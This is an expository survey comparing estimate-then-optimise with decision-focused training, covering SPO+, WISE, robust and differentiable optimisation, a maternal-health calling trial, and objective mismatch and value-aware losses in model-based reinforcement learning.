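Hu and colleagues also ran a simulation closer to real planning problems. A traveller crosses a 5 × 5 grid with 40 road segments, whose average costs depend on five features through a polynomial with 31 terms. Training directly on decision cost was computationally too hard, so they used SPO+, a smoother substitute loss. They tested three model classes on up to 1,000 records.

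When the class contained the true polynomial, estimate-then-optimise had lower regret. When both methods had to use a plain linear model of the five features, SPO+ had lower regret because it found a linear model that chose better routes, though its regret could still be high in absolute terms. With the third class, a flexible kernel model that predicts from similar past cases, estimate-then-optimise again did better, and its regret approached zero almost as fast as with the true polynomial.

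The kernel result helps supporters most, since no analyst had to know the true formula. But it is a favourable case, with a smooth function of only five features. The theory also doesn't directly cover SPO+, so the experiment supports the general argument but does not test the rates in the table.

### One model for many decisions

Supporters also have practical reasons for keeping prediction separate. A model of travel times can serve a delivery firm, an ambulance service and a commuter, and it remains useful when a road closes or a firm buys more vans. Mandi, Kotary and colleagues (2023), in a survey and benchmark also titled *Decision-Focused Learning*, acknowledge that decision-aware methods usually tailor the model to one optimisation task. In their example of parcel delivery, the stops change daily, so each day brings a new routing problem. It was still an open question how well a model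 trained on one such problem would do on the next.

Suppose the true probability of a flood is 0.2 and the flood would cause damage of 10. One household can prevent the damage by spending 1, so it should act whenever the probability is above 0.1. Its neighbour would have to spend 3, so it should act only above 0.3. A model trained on the first household's decisions could predict 0.9 without making those decisions worse, since that household should act anyway. But the neighbour would then spend 3 to avoid an expected loss of 2, whereas the correct forecast of 0.2 would lead both households to the right decision.

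Research on omniprediction formalises the goal of predicting first and optimising second. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (2025) describes an omnipredictor as a single model of a yes-or-no outcome that lets a decision-maker choose the loss function later, without retraining. For every loss in some broad family, the model must do nearly as well as the best model in a comparison class, but its predictions need not match the true probabilities.

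*Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond* (Liu, Luo and Ratliff, 2026) shows that a single forecaster can compete on squared error, log loss and many other losses at once, even when forecasts are made one after another and an adversary may choose the outcomes. Its average shortfall per forecast shrinks to zero. But no forecaster can do this for every bounded loss that rewards honest probabilities. Some of these losses jump at an arbitrary threshold, and for any forecaster there is a sequence of outcomes and a loss for which the expected shortfall is at least 1/12 per forecast, even against two simple models.

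Omniprediction also requires special training. In *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses*, Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025) show that one common method needs more data than necessary, and they design a more direct algorithm. An ordinary regression from a misspecified class lacks the guarantee that omniprediction provides, so the argument from reuse is strongest when the model is close to the truth.

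Separate predictions are also easier to check. An analyst can compare a predicted travel time with the recorded one, and a dispatcher can overrule a forecast that looks wrong. Hu and colleagues consider this crucial because most such tools advise a person who makes the final choice. According to *DFF* (2025), a paper on fine-tuning existing predictive models for decisions, training on the decision loss makes accuracy harder to control and can leave predictions without physical meaning. A model that doubled every travel time would lead to the same routes, but nobody could use it to estimate an arrival time.

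The last practical argument is that predicting first takes less training time. Most decision-aware methods call an optimiser repeatedly during training. In a scheduling benchmark by Mandi and colleagues, several of them took almost 100 times as long per pass through the data as ordinary training. The hardest instance took 0.1 seconds to solve, so 100 passes over 1,000 records would need nearly three hours for solving alone. This argument is getting weaker. Wan and Liu propose a decision-aware loss that needs no optimiser during training. It gives more weight to records with large costs and trains the model to predict only the relative sizes of the costs. On a grid of roads, it trained 4 to 100 times faster than other decision-aware methods, with competitive regret.

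### Enlarging the model class

Supporters of estimate-then-optimise respond to misspecification by using a richer model. Because they treat prediction as a separate step, they can use any regression method, including methods like gradient boosting that are awkward to train on decision cost. If a straight line puts the driver's switching point in the wrong place, they would fit a curve.

More flexible methods need more data. Hu and colleagues prove a rate for a method that assumes only that average costs vary smoothly with the features. With five features, costs that are smooth to second order, and α = 1, their upper limit on regret shrinks like n^(−4/9). A hundred times as much data divides that limit by about 8, rather than by 100 as it would if the analyst knew the right formula.

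Opponents reply that real model classes are never exactly right, however large. Hu and colleagues call a perfectly specified linear model unrealistic, and even their kernel class could only approximate the true costs. Elmachtoub and colleagues find that estimate-then-optimise can have the advantage when the class is nearly right, but decision-aware training does better once the class is wrong enough. With unlimited data and a wrong class, training on decision cost finds the best decision rule the class allows, while estimate-then-optimise may settle on a worse one.

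## The case for training a model on the cost of its decisions

Every practical model of traffic, demand or human behaviour makes errors, so supporters of decision-aware training ask where those errors should fall. Donti, Amos and Kolter (2017) point out in *Task-based End-to-end Model Learning in Stochastic Optimization* that when the model class does not contain the true distribution, training on log loss gives up accuracy in some regions to gain it in others. It does so without regard to the decision, and the analyst can hardly see how accuracy is being traded. For example, a car's image classifier may be equally inaccurate whether it mistakes a pedestrian or a rubbish bin for a tree, but only the first mistake is likely to kill someone. Training should therefore put unavoidable errors where they do not change the action.

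A class of models with no accurate member may still contain one that leads to perfect decisions. *Addressing Misspecification in Contextual Optimization* (Bennouna, Amin and colleagues, 2024) therefore measures how wrong a class is by the lowest regret that any of its members can achieve. In the made-up two-road example, some straight line has zero regret, so the class of straight lines is not wrong by this measure, even though least squares picks a line that leads to poor decisions.

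### Why the decision loss is hard to minimise

Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, define the decision loss for problems with linear costs. Let c be the list of true costs, ĉ the list of predicted costs, and w(c) the cheapest plan when the costs are c. Then

decision loss = c·w(ĉ) − c·w(c)

where the dot means multiplying each item's cost by its amount in the plan and adding up the results. The first term is the true cost of the plan chosen from the predictions, and the second is the true cost of the best plan. Elmachtoub and Grigas call this the SPO loss, after the title of their paper.

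Suppose that two roads actually cost 3 and 5. A prediction that makes the first road cheaper has a loss of 0, and one that makes the second cheaper has a loss of 2. Most training methods adjust a model in small steps using the gradient, which measures how the loss responds to a slight change in the prediction. If the model predicts 9 and 4, moving to 8.9 and 4.1 leaves the loss at 2. The gradient is therefore zero and provides no signal to lower the first prediction. The loss changes only at a tie, where it jumps between 0 and 2 and has no gradient.

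When several plans tie for the lowest predicted cost, Elmachtoub and Grigas assume that the optimiser picks the one with the highest true cost. If training counted the one with the lowest true cost instead, a model could get a perfect score of 0 by predicting zero for every cost, since all plans would then tie.

Minimising the decision loss is still hard for methods that don't use gradients. With two actions, the problem includes, as a special case, the standard task of finding the classifier that makes the fewest mistakes. That task is NP-hard in many cases, so no known method solves every large instance quickly.

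### A smoother substitute

Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore train on a substitute called SPO+:

SPO+ loss = max over w of (c·w − 2ĉ·w) + 2ĉ·w(c) − c·w(c)

The maximum is over all possible plans and is reached by one with a high true cost but a low predicted cost. The term 2ĉ·w(c) is twice the predicted cost of the truly best plan, so training tends to lower that prediction. The last term does not depend on the model and makes the loss zero when the prediction is perfect.

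The formula is easier to read after rearrangement. Call the difference between a plan's cost and that of the truly best plan its extra cost. The SPO+ loss is then the largest value, over all plans, of

true extra cost − 2 × predicted extra cost

The SPO+ loss is zero when every plan's predicted extra cost is at least half its true extra cost. For the roads that cost 3 and 5, with predicted costs ĉ₁ and ĉ₂, it equals 2 + 2 × (ĉ₁ − ĉ₂), or zero if that is negative.

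| Predicted costs | Road chosen | Decision loss | SPO+ loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 5 | first | 0 | 0 |
| 4 and 4.5 | first | 0 | 1 |
| 4.5 and 4 | second | 2 | 3 |
| 9 and 4 | second | 2 | 12 |

The SPO+ loss is never below the decision loss. The maximum includes the plan that the optimiser chose, and because that plan has the lowest predicted cost, its predicted extra cost is zero or negative. Its expression is therefore at least the decision loss. SPO+ is also convex in the prediction, because the expression for each plan is linear in ĉ and a maximum of linear expressions is always convex. It therefore has no local minima above the global minimum where training could get stuck.

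At each training step, the solver finds the best plan for the costs 2ĉ − c. If it picks the second road when the first is actually better, the step lowers the predicted cost of the first road and raises the predicted cost of the second. The solver can be any program that returns a best plan, including one for whole-number problems, but a slow solver makes training slow.

In their shortest-path experiments, Elmachtoub and Grigas found that the benefit of training on decision cost generally grew with misspecification. When the true costs were highly nonlinear, a linear model trained with SPO+ beat even a random forest, a flexible method that averages many decision trees. This is the best early evidence against the advice to just use a more flexible model.

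### What the guarantee leaves out

Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that, with unlimited data and an unrestricted model class, minimising SPO+ also minimises the decision loss if the costs have a continuous distribution that is symmetric about its mean and gives every region some probability. There must also be more than one possible plan, and a single best plan for the mean costs. *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method* (Heyuan Liu and Paul Grigas, 2021) adds bounds showing that a small excess in SPO+ loss implies a small excess in decision loss.

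Under the theorem's original conditions, the best SPO+ prediction is the mean cost, which least squares also finds. The theorem therefore shows that SPO+ works in cases where least squares already works. It does not cover misspecified models, which are the main reason for using SPO+.

The symmetry condition matters too, because delays are often lopsided, as in the earlier example of the driver choosing between two roads. The steady road always costs 6, while the risky one costs 4 on nine days in ten and 50 on the tenth. The steady road costs less on average, at 6 against 8.6. If the model predicts these averages, its mean SPO+ loss is about 10.4. If it wrongly predicts that the risky road costs 1 less than the steady one, the loss falls to 4.6, the lowest possible. Training with SPO+ therefore leads the driver to choose the wrong road, even with unlimited data and no restriction on the predictions.

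SPO+ can also fail under misspecification. Suppose that three roads have true costs of 1, 2 and 11, and that the model class contains only two models. Model A predicts 1, 2 and 2, which leads to the best road. Model B predicts 2, 1 and 11, which leads to the second road and a decision loss of 1. The SPO+ loss is nevertheless 8 for A and 3 for B, because A greatly underestimates the cost of the third road, although not by enough to change the choice. Least squares would also select B, since the total squared error is 81 for A and 2 for B.

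Bennouna and colleagues warn of this kind of failure, although in their numerical example the formula leads SPO+ to the right model, with a loss of 0 against 19. They propose a different substitute that, under mild assumptions, is minimised by exactly the models that minimise the decision loss, whether or not the model class contains the truth. For linear models, they prove that every point where gradient training could settle is a global minimum. In their experiments, the method beat both SPO+ and ordinary prediction once misspecification was fairly high.

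Elmachtoub and Grigas also show how predictions can lose their meaning. With their 20 records of two roads' costs, any two lines that cross between x = 0.8 and x = 0.9, with the better road's line lower on each side, lead to the right choice of road every time, however badly they fit the data. They suggest combining the decision loss with squared error, and Donti and colleagues recommend a weighted mixture of task cost and log loss. With a small weight on accuracy, training can select the model closest to the data among those that lead to equally good decisions. The predictions then regain some meaning, though a reader still can't treat them as the best available forecasts.

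### Differentiating through the optimiser

When costs are smooth and curved, training can use the true cost of the decision without a substitute. Suppose an electricity operator chooses an output z to minimise the expected cost under a model with parameter θ. At the best z, the slope of expected cost with respect to z is zero. Write this slope as F(z, θ). If θ changes slightly, z has to move just enough to keep F at zero, so

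dz/dθ = −(∂F/∂θ) / (∂F/∂z)

Multiplying this by the effect of z on the actual cost gives the gradient for training. Donti and colleagues extend the method to problems with constraints. They differentiate the KKT conditions, the equations that an optimal plan must satisfy, and solve the resulting linear equations for all the derivatives at once.

Suppose the operator tries to match forecast demand with a plant that can produce at most 100 units. Raising a forecast from 90 to 91 raises output by 1, but raising it from 120 to 121 changes nothing. The gradient is zero for forecasts above 100, so training does not teach the model to distinguish between levels of demand that the plant cannot meet.

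In the main historical test, a neural network forecast the next day's demand on a real power grid, and an optimiser used the forecast to schedule generation for each of the 24 hours. The optimiser faced penalties for producing too little or too much and a limit on how fast output could change. Donti and colleagues compared a network trained on the scheduling cost with one trained on squared error. The task-trained network's schedules cost 38.6 per cent less, although its forecasts were less accurate. They cost only 8.6 per cent less than those of a network trained on squared errors weighted by their cost. Much of the saving therefore came from weighting the errors, which an analyst can do without differentiating through the optimiser.

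One could also skip the forecast and train a network to output the schedule directly, but Donti and colleagues found that this did worse than their method. *End-to-End Stochastic Optimization with Energy-Based Model* (2022), which uses the same scheduling task, attributes this to the amount of data such a network needs to rediscover the structure of the problem. The paper's method keeps the forecast but replaces differentiation through the solver with an explicit function that approximates the cost landscape.

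The formula for dz/dθ divides by ∂F/∂z, the curvature of the expected cost. In a linear problem this curvature is zero, and the best plan jumps from one corner of the set of possible plans to another as θ changes. Researchers often add a small curved penalty during training to get usable gradients, but the model is then trained with a different decision rule from the one used in practice.

### Training and acting with the same cautious rule

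Tan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated Learning and Robust Optimization*, keep the curved penalty in both places. Their rule chooses the plan that minimises

ĉ·w + (k/2) × (w₁² + w₂² + …)

where a larger k means more caution. They show that, with suitable settings, this amounts to choosing the plan with the lowest worst-case cost when the true costs may lie anywhere within a certain distance of the prediction.

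For a fleet that can divide its trips between two roads, the share on the first road is

1/2 + (ĉ₂ − ĉ₁)/(2k)

limited to between 0 and 1. With k = 2, predicted costs of 4.0 and 4.1 put 52.5 per cent of trips on the first road. If the predictions swap, the share falls to 47.5 per cent, whereas an ordinary optimiser would move the whole fleet. Caution also has a price. If the model correctly predicts costs of 3 and 4, a quarter of the trips still take the worse road.

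This gradual response gives training a useful gradient. Tan and colleagues first fit the model with RSPO+, a convex substitute for the decision cost, then refine it by following the gradient of the actual cost. In a portfolio problem, the refinement improved decisions on new cases and left prediction error broadly unchanged. The substitute is guaranteed to favour the right decisions only if k is below a computable threshold. Above it, training can settle on a worse model even with unlimited data.

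Another test of the method simulated transport planning with 100 routes, 60 features and 80 training records. All the models were linear, while the true costs depended on a weighted sum of the features raised to a power from 1 to 4. At power 1, RSPO+ and SPO+ did about equally well. At every higher power RSPO+ made better decisions, and its lead grew as the true costs became less linear, even though its predictions were less accurate than those of SPO+ at every power.

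This is good evidence that prediction error can rank models wrongly, but the accuracy comparison is between two decision-aware methods, not between RSPO+ and least squares. Least squares produced the worst decisions, but with 60 features and only 80 records, the cause was probably estimation error as well as misspecification. RSPO+ also lost most of its lead over SPO+ when the number of records doubled to 160, which suggests that part of its benefit comes from being conservative when data are scarce.

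### Training without a solver

The loss that Wan and Liu designed to avoid the solver, called WISE, is

WISE loss = |c| × (distance between ĉ and c/|c|)²

where |c| is the length of the cost vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Dividing by |c| keeps only the relative sizes of the costs, and multiplying by |c| gives more weight to expensive cases, where a bad plan loses more.

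The method needs both steps. In the example of the driver, WISE leads to predictions of about 0.52 for the steady road and 0.75 for the risky one, which are in the same proportion as the true averages of 6 and 8.6. The driver takes the steady road, which is the right choice, whereas SPO+ led to the wrong one. Without the multiplication by |c|, the predictions would be about 0.76 and 0.60, and the driver would take the risky road. With an unrestricted model class and unlimited data, WISE leads to the best decisions without assuming symmetry.

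However, the WISE formula does not account for which plans are possible. Two firms with the same cost records but different road networks would train identical models. This makes the model easier to reuse, but training cannot move errors away from the boundaries where one firm's decision changes. The experiments are consistent with this account. In a problem of packing items under two capacity limits, Wan and Liu found the clearest gains when records were few and misspecification was mild. On the road grid, WISE beat the other decision-aware methods when misspecification was low but was only competitive with them when it was high.

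### A field trial with 9,000 mothers

Simulations can't show whether decision-aware training helps when nobody knows the true model. The best field evidence comes from ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit that sends automated health messages by phone to pregnant women and new mothers. About 22 per cent drop out within three months. Health workers can call women to encourage them to keep listening, but there are far more women than the workers can call.

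*Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that chooses whom to call. A mother counts as engaged in a given week if she listens to at least one message for more than 30 seconds. A neural network uses her registration details to predict her chance of being engaged next week in four cases: engaged now or not, each with and without a call. An optimiser converts these four probabilities into a score called the Whittle index, which is the reward for not calling that would make calling and not calling equally attractive. Workers call the mothers with the highest scores.

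The ordinary version of the network minimises log loss on past changes in engagement. The decision-aware version has the same structure but is trained to maximise estimated listening by differentiating through the scores. This matters because a useful ranking depends on how much difference a call makes. A model can predict well who will keep listening and still be poor at identifying whom a call would help, especially if most records describe weeks without a call.

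Another objection to this application is that decision-aware training requires costs nobody knows. SPO+ needs the cost of every item in every past case, including roads that no one drove, whereas least squares can learn from whichever costs were recorded. ARMMAN cannot know how a mother would have responded to a call she never received, so Verma and colleagues use off-policy evaluation, which estimates the results of a new calling rule from records made under an old one. Such estimates become unreliable when the two rules differ greatly.

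*Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) describes the method and tests it on data. The ordinary network had the lowest prediction loss, but the decision-aware one led to better calling decisions in every domain tested. Its advantage was larger with fewer records. This contradicts the simple expectation that decision-aware training needs more data because the decision loss discards information. Scoring each mother separately also keeps the amount of computation roughly proportional to the number of mothers.

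In the field trial, Verma and colleagues randomly assigned 9,000 mothers to three equal groups. One group received no live calls. In each of the other two, workers made 300 calls a week for six weeks, following the ordinary model in one group and the decision-aware model in the other. All the mothers continued to receive automated messages. The researchers measured the cumulative drop in engagement, which is the sum of each week's shortfall from the starting level.

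| Group | Engagement drops prevented | Reduction relative to no calls |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 181 | 10% |
| Decision-aware model | 560 | 31% |

The group without calls had 1,765 drops. The decision-aware model prevented 560 drops, 379 more than the ordinary model. One sentence in the paper gives 560 as the lead over the ordinary model, but the percentages show that it is the total prevented. Each model's group received 1,800 calls, so the decision-aware model prevented about 0.31 drops per call and the ordinary model about 0.10.

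Random assignment makes this much stronger evidence than a simulation, but the size of the gain remains uncertain. In an earlier seven-week trial with 23,003 mothers, calls chosen by an ordinary model reduced drops in engagement by 32 per cent compared with no calls, about as much as the decision-aware model achieved later. The two trials involved different mothers, so the earlier result does not invalidate the direct comparison, but it shows that the same general approach can perform very differently from one trial to the next.

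Engagement is a proxy for health. In a later study of 34,453 mothers, Verma and colleagues surveyed some of the mothers whom workers had called on the decision-aware model's advice, and similar mothers who had received no call. On a question about still taking calcium after delivery, the mothers who were called scored 0.306 on average and the others scored 0.244 (p = 0.041). For iron, the scores were 0.283 and 0.234, a difference that was not significant at the usual 5 per cent level (p = 0.098). These results support making the calls, but the study had no group chosen by an ordinary model, so it cannot show whether decision-aware training improved health.

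## World models in reinforcement learning that predict well and control badly

Most of the problems so far involve a single decision. A robot or a game-playing program makes a long series of decisions, and each one changes the situation for the next. Researchers in reinforcement learning call such a system an agent. It learns from rewards, which are numbers that measure how well it is doing, and its policy is its rule for picking an action in each state. Some agents also learn a world model and use it to plan.

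Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, write down the two things that such an agent optimises:

training: pick the model that maximises the sum of log p(next state | state, action) over past steps

control: pick the actions that maximise the expected total reward over the next T steps

Model-based reinforcement learning usually trains a model to maximise the likelihood of its one-step predictions, then uses the model to choose actions that maximise reward. Only the second objective includes reward. Lambert and colleagues named the gap between the two "objective mismatch".

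A common planner, the cross-entropy method, draws many random sequences of actions and runs each one through the model. It keeps the sequences with the highest predicted reward, draws new ones similar to them, and repeats this several times. The agent then carries out the first action of the resulting plan, observes the result, and plans again.

### Small errors over many steps

To look 50 steps ahead, the planner feeds each prediction back into the model 50 times. Fix the actions, and let F(s) be the true next state after s and F̂(s) the model's prediction. Suppose that the planner has reached an imagined state ŝ when the true state would be s. One step later, the distance between imagination and truth is

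|F̂(ŝ) − F(s)| ≤ |F̂(ŝ) − F(ŝ)| + |F(ŝ) − F(s)| ≤ ε + L × |ŝ − s|

Here ε is the largest one-step error, and L is the largest factor by which one step of the true dynamics can multiply the distance between two states. With ε = 0.01, the upper bound on the error after 50 steps is about 0.1 if L is 0.9, 0.5 if L is 1, and 11.6 if L is 1.1. A pole balanced on its end resembles the last case, because a small difference in its angle grows as it tips.

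The first term also requires the model to be accurate at ŝ, a state the planner simulated that may not appear in the data. A test of one-step accuracy on recorded states does not check this.

Replanning after every action limits the damage, since the agent discards its imagined states and starts again from a real one. But its next action still depends on how the imagined sequence ends. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) lists other remedies, such as training the model on predictions several steps ahead, training it to correct its own errors, and tracking its uncertainty.

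The usual justification for one-step training is a theorem known as the simulation lemma. In the version that Wei and colleagues give, the error in a policy's predicted total reward is at most

[√2 × γ × R / (1 − γ)²] × (√ε₁ + 2√ε₂)

where γ is the discount factor and R the largest possible reward per step. ε₁ is the model's average KL divergence from the truth on the data, and ε₂ limits how far the new policy may depart from the one that collected the data. With γ = 0.99 and R = 1, total reward cannot exceed 100. To guarantee an error of at most 1, even with no change of policy, ε₁ would have to be about five billionths. And an agent that keeps ε₂ small cannot improve much on the behaviour it started with, although improvement is normally the aim.

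*A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) gives a bound that better reflects how a planner works. The bound on the loss from planning depends on the largest gap between predicted and true cost among the plans the planner considers, as in the 2e bound for single decisions. Here too, the search favours plans whose cost the model underestimates. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) notes that higher average accuracy does not rule out disastrous choices.

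### What 3,400 small models showed

Lambert and colleagues tested the link between likelihood and reward on two simulated tasks. In cart-pole, a cart moves back and forth to keep a pole upright. In half-cheetah, a two-legged figure learns to run. They trained 1,000 models for cart-pole and 2,400 for half-cheetah, and measured the average reward that a planner earned with each model over ten trials.

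They also measured each model's likelihood on three sets of data: expert runs only, the states that an agent met while learning, and the whole range of states. On the expert runs, models with a higher likelihood tended to earn more reward. The correlation weakened as the data covered more of the state space, and on the full range there was no clear trend. Part of the reason is that a likelihood averaged over every state counts many states that a competent controller never enters.

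Training for longer could also make control worse. In cart-pole, the reward earned with probabilistic models peaked and then declined, while their loss on held-out data was still slowly improving after 500 passes through the training data. Choosing the model with the lowest held-out loss would therefore have given worse control than stopping when reward peaked.

In one experiment, Lambert and colleagues started from a cart-pole model with which the planner earned a reward of 176. They searched for changes to the network's last layer, which holds about 1 per cent of its parameters, that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. They brought the reward down to 98, measured over five trials, while the likelihood rose slightly. The planned actions looked much the same except around one moment, where a small change to the model altered the outcome.

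This shows that two models can have almost equal likelihood, even on data from the agent's own behaviour, and still lead to very different control. It does not show how often ordinary training produces a model that controls badly, because the researchers searched for one deliberately. The tasks were also small, and all the agents used one planning method. Accuracy still matters, since likelihood and reward rose together on expert runs, and the results suggest that it matters most in the states a good controller visits.

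Lambert and colleagues tried to exploit this by giving training records less weight the further they lay from an expert run. The change helped when there were few records, but performance declined when all the records lay very close to the expert run, because the agent then had no reliable model of what to do after drifting off it. The method also requires an expert run, which is usually what the agent is supposed to find.

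### The same question for newer models

Many recent world models use a network called an encoder to compress each image into a list of numbers, its latent state, and then predict the next latent state instead of the next image. Each encoder sets its own scale, so the prediction errors of two such models are not comparable. Cheung and He (2026), in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, solved this by training a separate decoder to estimate physical positions from the latent states of real images. They then froze the decoder and applied it to predicted latent states, which gave them errors in physical units.

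Researchers took a published model for PushT, a task in which a robot pushes a block to a target, and trained it for five more passes through the data. The first pass cut the one-step prediction error by 32 per cent and raised planning success from 90.0 to 94.4 per cent. The next four cut the remaining error by 11 per cent, but success rose by only 0.2 points. Across the 15 versions saved from the end of the first pass onward, the correlation between error and success was −0.010.

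Success may already have been too near its maximum to improve much, so Cheung and He looked separately at trials that began in positions rare in the data. Success in those trials started at 80 per cent, rose to 89.2 per cent after the first pass and was 87.5 per cent after the fifth.

The near-zero correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. If success had kept rising with accuracy at the rate seen in the first pass, the later gain in accuracy would have added about 1.5 points. Cheung and He say their test, with 50 trajectories, cannot detect effects smaller than about 4 to 7 points. Their result on a second task, steering through a doorway between two rooms, is harder to dismiss. Further training cut the error by 93 per cent and changed success by −0.7 points, with a 95 per cent interval from −4.2 to +3.1.

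### Simulated people as training partners

Robots that will work near people are often trained with models of human behaviour, and developers usually judge these models by how closely they resemble real people. In *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026) tested whether the most realistic model is also the best one to train with. They built eight models of motorway drivers and six of a person handing over an object, and trained a robot policy with each. They then tested every policy with a second set of the same kinds of model, fitted to separate data.

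No measure of realism reliably identified the best partner. One common measure, the Fréchet distance, compares the overall distribution of generated movements with that of real ones. In the handover task, a developer who relied on it would have picked the worst of the six partners under all 14 settings that Jiang and colleagues tried. Another measure, density, is higher when generated movements fall where real ones are common. A developer who relied on density would have picked good partners in the handover task, but on the motorway the quality of the choice depended on how the researchers had summarised the movements.

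Even training with the same kind of partner as the test model often did not produce the best policy. When the other cars followed the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard rule, the policy trained with that rule earned an average reward of 26.9. Policies trained with five of the other partners earned more, and three of those partners were neural networks whose simulated drivers crashed in 45 to 63 per cent of runs. Jiang and colleagues suggest that difficult partners provide useful practice up to a point, since drivers that moved at random and crashed more than 90 per cent of the time made poor partners.

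The tests used models in place of human drivers, so they do not show how the policies would perform with real people. The overall scores also average over all the test models, including the random drivers, so a policy's score partly depends on how well it handles behaviour that no person shows. The comparison under the Intelligent Driver Model avoids this second problem.

### A model with room for one quantity

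Limited capacity can produce objective mismatch even without long plans or unfamiliar states. Suppose an agent has to catch a ball while a cloud drifts across the background. The next state consists of the cloud's position u, with variance 9, and the ball's position v, with variance 1. The two positions are independent and each has mean zero. The model has only enough capacity to predict one of them exactly, so it predicts the mean, zero, for the other.

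squared error if the model tracks the cloud = 0 + 1 = 1

squared error if the model tracks the ball = 9 + 0 = 9

Training on squared error therefore selects the model that tracks the cloud. Now suppose the agent must step right or left before the ball lands, and its reward is v if it steps right and −v if it steps left. With the ball model, which has nine times the error of the cloud model, the agent always steps to the correct side. It earns the average absolute value of v, about 0.8 if v has a standard normal distribution, which is the highest average reward possible. With the cloud model, the agent predicts v = 0 every time and earns nothing on average.

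More data would not change the selection, because the model class is misspecified, but a change of units would. If someone recorded the ball's position in units a quarter of the size, its variance would be 16 and minimising squared error would select the ball, even though the task was the same. Maximum likelihood with a fitted spread for each quantity does not depend on units, but it favours whichever quantity the model can predict more precisely relative to its spread, regardless of that quantity's relevance to reward.

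### Scoring a model by the values it implies

Decision-aware training for single decisions has a counterpart here. The value V(s) of a state is the discounted total reward that the agent can expect from there on. One standard planning method, value iteration, starts from a rough estimate V₀ and improves it by repeating the update

Vₖ₊₁(s) = largest over actions a of [ r(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × Vₖ(s′) ]

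where r is the reward, P gives the true probability of each next state s′, and the sum runs over all next states. The world model enters only through that sum. If its probabilities P̂ give the right sum, the update is exact, even if P̂ is wrong about every individual state.

Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski (2017), in *Value-Aware Loss Function for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, turned this observation into a training loss. For a given value function V,

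value-aware loss = average over s and a of [ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]²

In the ball example, the next state is worth v if the agent stepped right and −v if it stepped left. The cloud model implies a value of 0 in both cases, so its loss is the average of v², which is 1. The ball model's loss is 0. Neither loss depends on the cloud's variance, and changing the units would not change which model has the lower loss.

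The true value function is unknown during training, so the original method guards against the worst case. It minimises the loss for whichever V in some large set makes the loss greatest. Farahmand (2018), in *Iterative Value-Aware Model Learning*, shows how this relates to maximum likelihood. For any state and action,

error in the sum ≤ √(2 × KL divergence) × largest size of V

A model that is close to the truth in KL divergence therefore gives nearly the right values, but the reverse is not true. If every state had the same value, every model would have a value-aware loss of zero, however wrong its predictions were.

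The worst case is hard to compute, and Farahmand's iterative method avoids computing it. In each round of value iteration, the agent fits a new model using the current value estimate Vₖ, then uses that model to calculate the next estimate, Vₖ₊₁. Farahmand proves that the error in one round is at most the lowest value-aware loss in the model class plus a term that shrinks as data accumulate. The lowest loss is an approximation error measured in value, and it can be zero even if the class contains no accurate model, as with the class of models that can represent either the cloud or the ball but not both. The proof assumes, among other things, a convex model class and fresh data in each round.

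Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe the whole set of models that would serve. For a policy π and any function v of the state, let

T(v)(s) = average of [ r(s, a) + γ × v(s′) ]

where π picks the actions and a model supplies the next states. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same T(v) for every policy and function in those sets.

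A model that predicts only what affects the agent's value estimates can be much smaller than a full model. In a world with 100 states and 4 actions, a full model needs a probability distribution over next states for each of the 400 pairs of state and action. Each distribution has 99 free numbers, which makes 39,600 in all. If the agent's value function gives the same value to every state within each of 5 groups, the model needs only the probability of landing in each group. That takes 4 free numbers per pair, or 1,600 in all. For this agent, the smaller model is as good as a perfect one, although the coarse value function may still limit how well the agent acts.

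Grimm and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood can fail to find a value-equivalent model even when the model class contains one. They also compared maximum likelihood with training for value equivalence on small tasks, including a ball-catching game and cart-pole, while limiting the model's capacity. Training for value equivalence led to better policies, and its advantage was greatest when capacity was most limited. The proof and the experiments both support the explanation based on capacity.

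### How MuZero learns without predicting images

MuZero, an agent that DeepMind introduced in 2019 for board games and Atari video games, applies a similar idea on a large scale. Its encoder turns the current observation into a latent state. A second network takes the latent state and an action and produces the next latent state and a predicted reward. A third network computes a value and a policy from each latent state.

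MuZero trains on recorded stretches of play. It encodes the first observation of a stretch, then runs its model forward with the actions the agent took, predicting a reward, a value and a policy at each step. The reward target is the reward the agent received. The value target is the discounted sum of the next few recorded rewards, plus a discounted estimate of the value of the state that follows. The policy target is the set of move probabilities that MuZero's search produced. No term in the loss compares a latent state with an image, so training does not push the network to store visual details, such as a drifting cloud, that don't help it predict these targets.

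Grimm and colleagues interpret MuZero and several earlier agents as approximate forms of value equivalence. They suggest that MuZero may have outperformed the others because its training involves many policies and functions, which may cover most of what planning requires.

According to *Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), earlier value-aware losses had brought little practical gain with deep networks, despite the theory behind them. The paper's own method keeps the ordinary squared error but weights the errors by how steeply the estimated value changes. In the ball example, errors about the cloud would get a weight of zero.

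### When a value-aware loss selects the wrong model

Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, found a flaw in the way developers usually compute these losses. The formula compares two averages, but in practice the computer draws one next state from the model and compares its value with that of one recorded next state. If the model is stochastic, meaning that it can produce different next states from the same starting point, this adds an unwanted term:

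average sampled loss = value-aware loss + variance of the model's predicted values + a constant

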